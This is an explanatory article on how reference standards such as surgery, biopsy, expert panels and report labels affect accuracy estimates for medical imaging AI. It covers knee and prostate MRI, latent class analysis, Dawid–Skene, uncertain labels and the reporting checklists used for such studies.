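Two tests in one clinic don't provide enough data to estimate their accuracy. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of torn knees) but only three independent counts, since the four combinations of results must add up to the total. A second clinic adds three counts and only one unknown, its own share of torn knees, for six of each. Using three tests in one clinic also gives as many independent counts as unknowns. There are seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of torn knees), and the eight combinations of results provide seven independent counts.

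The two-clinic design requires the clinics to have different shares of torn knees, because otherwise the second clinic only repeats the information from the first. Each test must be equally accurate in both clinics. The tests must also be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a knee is torn, the AI's answer doesn't help predict the radiologist's.

The first two requirements are hard to meet together. A sports clinic and a general practice would differ in the share of knees that are torn, but also in the kinds of tears. If fresh tears in athletes are easier to see than worn menisci in older patients, the tests are not equally accurate in both places.

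### When the AI and the radiologist share errors

Conditional independence is the hardest requirement for a medical AI to meet, because the AI and the radiologist read the same images and the AI may have learned from radiologists' reports. The next table shows the estimates Hui and Walter's method would give for the AI and the radiologist in the earlier example if their errors overlapped. It assumes enough knees that random sampling error is negligible. In every row, the true sensitivity and specificity are 90% and 90% for the AI and 85% and 95% for the radiologist.

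| Overlap of errors | AI, estimated sensitivity / specificity | Radiologist, estimated sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 90% / 90% | 85% / 95% |
| Half the greatest possible | 95% / 93% | 90% / 98% |
| Greatest possible | 100% / 95% | 95% / 100% |

Shared errors make both look more accurate than they are, because the method counts agreement above its calculated chance level as evidence that both are right. The researcher could not detect this from the output, because with six unknowns and six counts, the wrong estimates reproduce the observed results exactly in every row.

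A study of skin images shows how strongly such errors can cluster. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of neural network to classify skin lesions. All five misclassified the same images more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of those images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the dataset's labels, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on the 80 images the networks got right and 0.08 on the 190 they got wrong.

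Some of the 190 labels may be wrong, in which case the networks and the dermatologists were both right. Blurred or poor-quality images explain some of the difficulty, but they caused the dermatologists trouble in only 18 of the 270 cases. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images (kappa 0.28, compared with 0.46), so they were not all making the same mistake. Even so, latent class analysis has a problem if some images are hard for everyone.

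Researchers can add the two terms for shared errors, c1 and c0, to the model as further unknowns. With two tests in two clinics, the model then has eight unknowns but still only six counts from which to estimate them. As Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) describe in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, the data no longer contain enough information for a unique answer. Researchers must bring in outside information about some of the unknowns or accept a range of answers.

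Surgery can help because it is a different kind of test from reading a scan. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* uses the same reasoning to evaluate four tests for a gut infection in sheep and goats. Its model allows for shared errors between the two tests that measure antibodies, but treats them as independent of the other two, which look for the bacterium itself. Similarly, the AI and the radiologist may share errors because both read scans, while arthroscopy could be treated as independent of them because it looks at the joint directly.

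With surgery as a third test in two clinics, the model has ten unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities, the proportion of torn knees in each clinic, and two terms for errors that the AI and the radiologist share. The two clinics provide fourteen independent counts, which is enough in principle to estimate how much the AI and the radiologist err together. A single clinic would provide only seven counts for nine unknowns, too few to estimate them all.

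This still assumes that the surgeon's errors are unrelated to those of the AI and the radiologist. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) gives the severity of a condition as one reason such assumptions fail. A tiny tear, for example, may be hard to see on MRI and to feel with a probe. A surgeon who has read the MRI report may also repeat the radiologist's mistake. The counts also have to come from every knee or a fair sample, so selection for surgery needs its own correction, such as Begg and Greenes's.

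### Several readers and the Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene published a related method in 1979 for observers who judge the same cases. It gives more weight to observers who seem more reliable and doesn't need the right answers in advance. Suppose three radiologists read images of the same six knees and mark each tear they report with a +.

| Knee | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Starting probability of a tear | After one round | After two rounds |
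|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | 100% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 2 | + | + | + | 100% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 3 | + | + | − | 67% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 4 | − | − | + | 33% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | − | − | − | 0% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 6 | − | − | − | 0% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

The algorithm starts from the share of readers who reported a tear in each knee. These shares add up to three torn knees out of six. It then estimates each reader's accuracy as if the shares were the true probabilities of a tear. Reader A reported tears in knees 1, 2 and 3, which account for 2.67 of the three tears, so A's sensitivity is 8/9. Reader C reported tears in knees 1, 2 and 4, which account for 2.33, so C's sensitivity is 7/9. Each reader's specificity equals their sensitivity, and reader B's figures match A's.

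Next, the algorithm uses these accuracies to recalculate the probability that each knee is torn. If knee 3 is torn, the chance of the three answers it received is 8/9 × 8/9 × 2/9 = 0.176. If it is intact, the chance is 1/9 × 1/9 × 7/9 = 0.010. Half the knees are torn, so the probability of a tear is 0.176/(0.176 + 0.010), or 95%. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. In this example, the final estimates are perfect accuracy for A and B and a sensitivity and specificity of 67% for C.

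In this example, the result is the same as a majority vote. On a larger set of scans, the weights can make the result differ from the majority vote. If half the knees are torn, and one reader has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% while two others have 70% for both, a knee that only the better reader calls torn has a 78% probability of being torn.

The algorithm recovers what the readers collectively believe. Suppose A and B trained in the same department, learned the same wrong sign, and so misread knee 3, which is intact, and knee 4, which is torn. Reader C read all six knees correctly, but the calculation is unchanged and still ranks C as the weakest reader.

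It also can't reveal a lesion that everyone misses. If knee 6 has a torn root that doesn't show on the scan, its estimated probability of a tear falls to almost zero, and adding readers would make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Scoring an AI against uncertain labels

A final label doesn't show how close the decision was. An AI that contradicts five unanimous radiologists has probably made a mistake, but one that contradicts a three-to-two majority may not have. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled for nine findings. Three other radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% when they had split three to two. The 63% is close to the 60% one would expect if a new radiologist were as likely as the first five to side with the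 majority.

A weak AI can therefore score as well as radiologists on images whose labels are disputed. For tubes, wires and other support devices, the three radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 on the unanimous images, more than 22 points ahead of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the evenly split images, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the AI models about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement. The unanimous images are best for telling a good reader from a poor one, but they are a poor test of how an AI handles difficult scans.

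Researchers can also record the experts' disagreement in the label. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) count an image as 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative if six of ten experts report a tear (*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*). In the earlier example of five knees, the AUC was 0.83 if the knee for which the model's score was 0.6 was intact, and 1 if it was torn. If half the experts call that knee torn, the AUC with fractional labels is 0.88.

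On skin images and chest X-rays, such labels usually lowered the scores and often changed which model ranked first. Part of the drop comes from the formula, which doesn't give full credit for a knee that is half positive. An AI that ranked these five knees in perfect order of the experts' votes would still score only 0.96. The changes in ranking matter more, though the main experiments compared only four models on each task.

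In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) used data in which dermatologists had ranked the skin conditions they thought possible for each patient, out of 419 in total. The usual method gives a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third 1/3, adds up the weights for each condition, and treats the one with the highest total as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead drew 1,000 sets of probabilities consistent with the rankings, scored the AI against the most probable condition in each set, and averaged the results.

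For one patient, six dermatologists were divided mainly between melanoma and a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One AI's three suggestions included the haemangioma but not melanoma, and it was right in 70% of draws from a statistical model of the dermatologists' rankings. Another AI listed both diagnoses and was right in every draw. With a different statistical model of the same rankings, the first AI was right in 52% of draws.

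The top condition was clearly uncertain for at least a quarter of the patients. Over the whole test set, an AI's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws, and the usual method typically overestimated it. The size of these effects depends on a setting for how far to trust the dermatologists, and Stutz and colleagues tried a range of values because the right one is generally unclear.

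The choice of statistical model mattered even more in Olayinka's October 2026 study of breast pathology. Five pathologists had marked cell nuclei on tissue images from five patients, once without an algorithm's suggestions and once with them. Olayinka compared their answers at 1,144 places with those of a separate AI. The AI agreed with the pathologists 54.7% of the time in both conditions. However, in 19.6% of the paired readings, a pathologist agreed with the AI in one condition but not the other, and the changes in each direction almost cancelled out.

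In a model of the pathologists' answers alone, the AI's estimated agreement with a future pathologist was 52.8% without suggestions (95% interval 52.2% to 53.5%). The estimate was 57.9%, outside that interval, in a model where some nuclei are easier for both people and the AI to detect. When Olayinka also varied how strongly the AI and the pathologists agreed for other reasons, and left out one patient at a time, the estimates for the two conditions ranged from about 41% to 65%. That range is about 24 points wide and the first interval only about 1, so reporting the interval alone would have left out most of the uncertainty.

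The difference between the two conditions varied much less, staying within about 1 percentage point of zero across these analyses. In simulations, too, the models usually estimated differences more accurately than absolute levels. But when the AI and the pathologists shared more errors in one condition than in the other, the estimated difference was off by more than 2 percentage points, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. The same could happen in a knee study that compared an AI's agreement with radiologists before and after they started using it, because radiologists who see its output may begin to repeat its mistakes.

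## How published evaluations and guidance choose a reference standard

Most developers of knee AI evaluate it against existing labels or clinicians' readings. Far fewer use surgical findings, and some papers don't name a reference standard. *MRI deep learning models for assisted diagnosis of knee pathologies* (Mead, Cross and colleagues, 2024) reviews 54 studies of knee abnormalities in general. *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection* covers 52 models for ACL tears, and *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence* (Mohammadi, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 studies of the meniscus.

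| Reference standard | Knee AI (54 studies) | ACL AI (52 models) | Meniscus AI (28 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing labels, reports or datasets | 37% | 42% | 11% |
| Clinicians' readings | 28% | 37% | 79% |
| Surgical findings | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| Surgical findings and another source | 6% | – | 4% |
| None named | 19% | – | 4% |

The surgical shares are probably a little too low, because the reviews misclassify some studies. Mohammadi and colleagues list the Zurich meniscus study under expert consensus, although in that study Fritz and colleagues scored their network against surgery. Mead and colleagues put Minamoto's ACL study under clinicians' opinion and Germann's under combined standards, although both used arthroscopy. Counting both ACL studies as surgical would raise the surgical share in the first column from 11% to 15%.

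The studies that named no standard reported higher average sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and AUC than the others. Mead and colleagues suspect that less rigorous testing or biased reporting explains the difference. But they count ten such studies (19%) in their results and 14 (26%) in their discussion of limitations. Most of the ten also did have a standard. The review lists five of them as using public collections of scans, which come with labels, and the ACL and meniscus reviews identify a standard for three more. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence about what happens when an AI has no proper reference standard.

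### What recent knee evaluations can claim

In 2025, a Chinese team published a system that checks knee MRIs for nine kinds of abnormality, including meniscal tears, cartilage defects, ligament injuries and cysts. The sample was 14,962 exams from 13,419 patients, according to *Multi-task Deep Learning System Enhances Integrated Non-invasive MRI Diagnosis*, a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The reference standard came from the MRI scans and their reports, with little arthroscopic confirmation. For meniscal tears, cartilage defects and ACL tears, the AUC was 0.898 on the internal test set and 0.852 and 0.812 on two external ones. For the other six abnormalities, the AUC on the same three sets was 0.815, 0.744 and 0.774, respectively.

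The team also ran a randomised trial on the second external set, in which radiologists who had the system's help were 4.2% to 8.8% more accurate and saved about half a minute per exam. Randomisation makes it likely that the AI caused these gains, but it doesn't correct errors in the reference standard. If a radiologist saw a real tear that the original report had missed, then dropped the finding because the AI didn't flag it, the trial would count that as an improvement. The time saved is the more secure result because it doesn't depend on the reference standard.

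The reference standard does not support one of the claims in the summary. HKUST says the system helps with difficult cases, including old injuries of the posterior cruciate ligament (the ACL's counterpart at the back of the joint) that look normal on MRI. A standard based on the scan and its report is unlikely to identify such injuries.

Report labels also make it hard to tell why an AI does worse at a new hospital. In Vuskov and colleagues' study of 23 knee conditions, medical students extracted the labels from reports, and two radiologists checked them. Three radiologists at a practice in Cologne had written the reports for the main dataset, and 14 at a hospital in Aachen had written those for the external one. The AUC for cartilage damage on the shinbone fell from 0.85 in Cologne to 0.74 in Aachen. The AI may have read the Aachen scans less well, or the Aachen radiologists may have reported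 slight damage differently. Having the same experts read both sets of scans again would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Chan, Chan and Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Model (LLM) (Generative Pre-trained Transformer 5 (GPT-5))*, tested the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model with no special training on knees. They gave it images from 100 MRNet exams, half of them with a meniscal tear, and asked whether each showed a tear, yes or no. Sensitivity was 84% (95% confidence interval 72% to 92%) and specificity was 68% (54% to 79%).

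Chan and colleagues state that three musculoskeletal radiologists set the labels by majority vote, but this is probably a mix-up over the word "validation". The three radiologists labeled the 120 exams that Stanford kept hidden for its competition. Chan and colleagues used the public data, which includes a different set of 120 "validation" exams. The developers had used that set for tuning, and its labels came from routine reports. If Chan and colleagues took their 100 exams from the tuning set, the 84% and 68% measure agreement with routine reports, and comparing them with MRNet's 71% and 74% mixes two reference standards.

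*OrthoDiffusion* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used surgical findings to label the knee exams of patients who had surgery. For everyone else, three sports-medicine specialists labeled the scans independently, without seeing the original reports, and settled disagreements by discussion. The study trained its model on 15,948 unlabeled exams, then used 10,940 labeled exams to teach it to detect eight knee abnormalities and to test it. The average AUC was 0.908, with 0.970 for ACL injuries, 0.872 for medial meniscus tears and 0.850 for lateral meniscus tears.

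This is differential verification. In many of the pairs that the AUC compares, a surgeon inspected the torn knee but only the specialists judged the intact one. Those pairs may be easy to tell apart, since operated tears tend to be large and many unoperated knees are healthy, so the combined AUC could be higher than the AUC among operated or unoperated patients alone. Separate figures for the two groups would show whether this happened, and only the figure for operated patients would support a claim about surgical findings.

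Surgery is also a poor standard for joint effusion, one of the eight abnormalities. The amount of fluid can change between the scan and the operation, and surgeons fill the joint with fluid during arthroscopy. The specialists' reading of the scan is the better standard for effusion, even in patients who had surgery.

### Prostate MRI and the men without a biopsy

Tissue diagnosis is much more common in prostate imaging than in knee imaging. In a biopsy, a doctor takes thin cores of prostate tissue with a needle, and a pathologist grades any cancer under a microscope. The usual target condition for AI is clinically significant cancer, meaning grade group 2 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5. Radiologists rate their suspicion on a separate five-point scale called PI-RADS. Men with a score of 3 or more normally have a biopsy, but men with a 1 or 2 often don't, so researchers have to decide how to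 classify those who don't.

SCARLET-1, a large study from October 2026, tested an AI called PI-CAI-2B on men from three earlier trials. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.86 in PRIME, a trial of men with suspected cancer, and 0.89 and 0.84 in two screening trials. The study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), classifies men without a biopsy as negative if at least two expert radiologists agreed on a PI-RADS score of 2 or lower. About 33% of the men in PRIME, and 67% and 59% of those in the screening trials, had no biopsy or follow-up to confirm a negative scan.

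For these men, a cancer that the radiologists missed cannot count as a correct detection by the AI. Saha and colleagues assume that about 3% of men with a negative scan have significant cancer. In the smaller screening trial, that would be about 7 of the 229 unverified men, compared with about 16 known cancers in the whole trial. If the AI flagged all seven, they would count as false alarms, and missing them would not lower its score.

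Saha and colleagues therefore chose agreement with the standard-of-care diagnosis as their main measure. A test of accuracy would have had to exclude every man without a valid reference result. They still planned to calculate AUCs, using multiple imputation to fill in the missing results. For each unverified man, a computer draws at random whether he had cancer, starting from the 3% and adjusting for his age and level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. The researchers repeat this 100 times and average the AUCs. The draws don't depend on the AI's score, so if the AI did detect some of the missed cancers, the adjusted AUC would be too low.

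### How SCARLET-1 compared the AI with radiologists

Hall reports that the AI agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis for 83% of the men in PRIME, compared with 67.4% for unassisted radiologists. The protocol indicates that the second figure is an estimate from a different set of scans. In PI-CAI, an earlier study, 62 radiologists had read 400 scans and matched the diagnosis for 89.5% of the men with significant cancer and 58.1% of those without. Saha and colleagues expected 30% of the men in PRIME to have significant cancer, which gives:

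0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%

The radiologists agreed less often about men without cancer because the benchmark counts every score of 3 or more as positive, which catches most cancers but also causes many false alarms. The team set the AI's cut-off with Youden's J, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. In the protocol's simulation, an AI with an AUC of only 0.75 reaches 70.0% agreement at that cut-off, more than the radiologists' 67.5%, although it misses 36% of the cancers.

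That weak AI would also pass the protocol's test of whether an AI is interchangeable with radiologists. In PRIME, an AI passed if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above 62.5%, five points below the radiologists' estimate. With 476 men, the interval around 70% agreement has a lower end of about 66%.

Saha and colleagues conclude only that PI-CAI-2B performed comparably to standard-of-care readings. It had a much better AUC than the simulated AI, but its 15.6-point lead in agreement doesn't show that it reads scans better than radiologists. A comparison among men with tissue results gave mixed findings. At a stricter cut-off, the AI found over 26% more high-grade cancers in the larger screening trial but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the smaller one, it reduced unnecessary biopsies by over 19% and found about as many significant cancers as the radiologists.

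### Other ways to handle missing tissue

Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) set out a stepwise rule for labelling scans in *CONTEXT-PCa*, a protocol for a study at a London hospital trust. If a doctor took tissue within three months after the scan and before any treatment, the pathologist's result determines the label. Otherwise, the scan counts as negative if the report records no lesion, gives a highest suspicion score below 3, or explicitly calls the scan negative. The researchers exclude all other scans. Only a tissue result can make a scan positive, and Huang and colleagues call the negatives without tissue "presumed".

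This rule could affect the answer to the study's main question, which is whether an AI detects more cancer when it has clinical information, such as PSA, along with the images. Radiologists at the London hospitals can take PSA into account when they score suspicion. A man's PSA can therefore influence his label through both the radiologist's score and the decision to do a biopsy. If PSA improves the AI's agreement with the labels, part of the gain may come from predicting what doctors did. Restricting the analysis to men with tissue samples would remove the presumed negatives, but not the influence of PSA on who had a biopsy.

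Researchers can also limit a study to men who had a biopsy. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) describes a study, presented at RSNA's conference, that tested a commercial Siemens program on 600 men who had an MRI before a biopsy. None of them needed a presumed label, but the sample leaves out men whose doctors decided against a biopsy after a reassuring scan.

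The Siemens program's results also depended on which men were in the sample. Its AUC was 0.832 among the 358 men who had never had a biopsy, 0.822 among the 119 with an earlier negative biopsy, and 0.707 among the 123 already being monitored for diagnosed cancer. A different mix of these men would change the overall AUC of 0.813.

Follow-up can also confirm negative scans, since a missed significant cancer tends to become apparent later. *A comprehensive framework for multi-class prostate cancer classification using biparametric MRI* reports that more than three years of follow-up reconfirmed the negative scans in the PI-CAI data. Huang and colleagues, however, say PI-CAI presumes that unbiopsied men with a score of 1 or 2 have no significant cancer. The two descriptions may apply to different parts of the data, since Saha and colleagues call PI-CAI's test set of 1,000 exams fully verified.

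Biopsy isn't a perfect standard either, because the needles can miss a cancer. A pathologist who examines the whole prostate after its removal sees much more, but surgeons remove it mainly from men who already have a cancer diagnosis. *A Narrative Review of Artificial Intelligence in MRI-Guided Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* cites pooled AUCs of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.91) for models scored against biopsies and 0.88 (0.76 to 0.99) for those scored against removed prostates. The intervals overlap widely and the patients differ, so we can infer little from the difference in AUC about the quality of either standard.

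Some prostate studies use radiologists' readings even though tissue diagnosis is common. *Deep-learning computer-aided detection and classification of prostate lesions on biparametric MRI* lists radiologists' PI-RADS scores as the reference standard for 294 lesions among 442 men. Agreement with those scores shows how closely an AI matches radiologists' suspicion, but some suspicious lesions turn out to be harmless.

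### What checklists, bias tools and regulators ask for

Reporting checklists specify what authors should disclose but mostly leave the choice of reference standard to them. Under STARD 2015, authors should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, give reasons for choosing it if alternatives exist, and report whether the people who applied it knew the index test's result. STARD-AI adapts this checklist to AI studies. CLAIM has similar items and also covers who labeled the scans and how much the labelers varied.

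Studies often don't report how much labels varied between or within raters. According to *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection*, overall adherence to CLAIM in its 36 studies was 70.1%, but only 27% reported this variability. Without that figure, readers can't compare the AI's rate of disagreement to the labelers' own.

In their checklist for reviewers of imaging AI papers, Kline and colleagues write that the reference standard should be a widely accepted test or the gold standard for the diagnosis. They also accept diagnoses by experienced readers, especially for an algorithm "designed to detect radiologic abnormalities".

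Reviewers using this checklist give each of 35 items up to two points, for a maximum of 70. One item covers whether the paper defines and justifies its reference standard. A paper that scored zero on that item and full marks on the rest would have 68 points, well above the 60 at which Kline and colleagues suggest minor or no revision. They add that a zero on any item generally warrants major revision or rejection, so the total alone can mislead an editor.

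Assessors use QUADAS-2 to judge the risk of bias in diagnostic studies. They consider whether the reference standard is likely to classify the target condition correctly, whether the people applying it were unaware of the index test's result, whether the time between the two tests was suitable, and whether every patient received the same reference standard. QUADAS-2 doesn't specify which standards are good enough for a torn ligament, so two assessors can rate the same study differently.

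de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists*, show how lenient an assessment can be. They used QUADAS-2 on 40 studies of ACL tears and rated the reference standard as low risk in all of them, on the grounds that the models had been compared with "established public datasets". Their own inclusion criteria describe such datasets as based on clinical reports, which contain omissions and errors. The reason also can't apply to every study, because the criteria allowed surgical confirmation and expert consensus too. A dataset's popularity makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't make the labels correct.

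The 2025 ACL review used a different tool, PROBAST, and rated 94.4% of its studies as having a low risk of bias in how they determined the outcome. But it notes that the public datasets used for 22 of its 52 models often lacked a clearly specified ground truth. A favourable rating from either tool therefore doesn't replace checking where a study's labels came from.

None of these checklists or tools is law, although a journal can require authors to complete one before publication. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't bind manufacturers either. The FDA's 2022 guidance on software that helps radiologists detect abnormalities lists several possible bases for the reference standard, including biopsy, follow-up examinations and interpretation by clinicians, and recommends that companies explain their choice. The binding requirements are in legislation and in the regulations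 for each type of device, and a company still has to persuade the FDA that its evidence supports the product's intended use. None of the models in Mead and colleagues' review had regulatory approval, so those 54 studies don't show what evidence regulators have accepted for knee AI.

### Surgical proof or expert agreement

Researchers disagree about whether a developer needs evidence from outside the images before claiming that an AI is accurate. The main argument for requiring surgical or tissue proof is that a panel of radiologists can't reveal the errors it shares with the AI. Supporters also point out that patients and surgeons will take "accurate" to mean that the AI is right about the body. The 2025 ACL review recommends further testing against arthroscopy and follow-up, and the developers of the nine-abnormality system list the shortage of arthroscopic confirmation as a limitation.

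Supporters of expert panels, including Kline and colleagues, reply that much imaging software is meant only to find what a careful radiologist would find. RSNA designed its 2026 knee challenge on that basis. A panel can also judge every patient. Saha and colleagues add that a hospital considering an AI needs to know whether the AI can do the work of an average radiologist.

Current practice doesn't settle which standard is better, because researchers often use whatever labels their hospital or a public dataset already has. Much of the dispute is about what the software is supposed to detect. An AI might report a meniscal tear that the panel did not see but a surgeon later finds. A developer who counts this as a success is claiming that the AI detects tears in the meniscus itself, and the panel's reading can't be the final test of that claim. A developer who counts it as a false alarm, because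 the scan showed nothing that met the written reading rule, can use the panel as the standard but should claim only that the AI detects tears visible on MRI.
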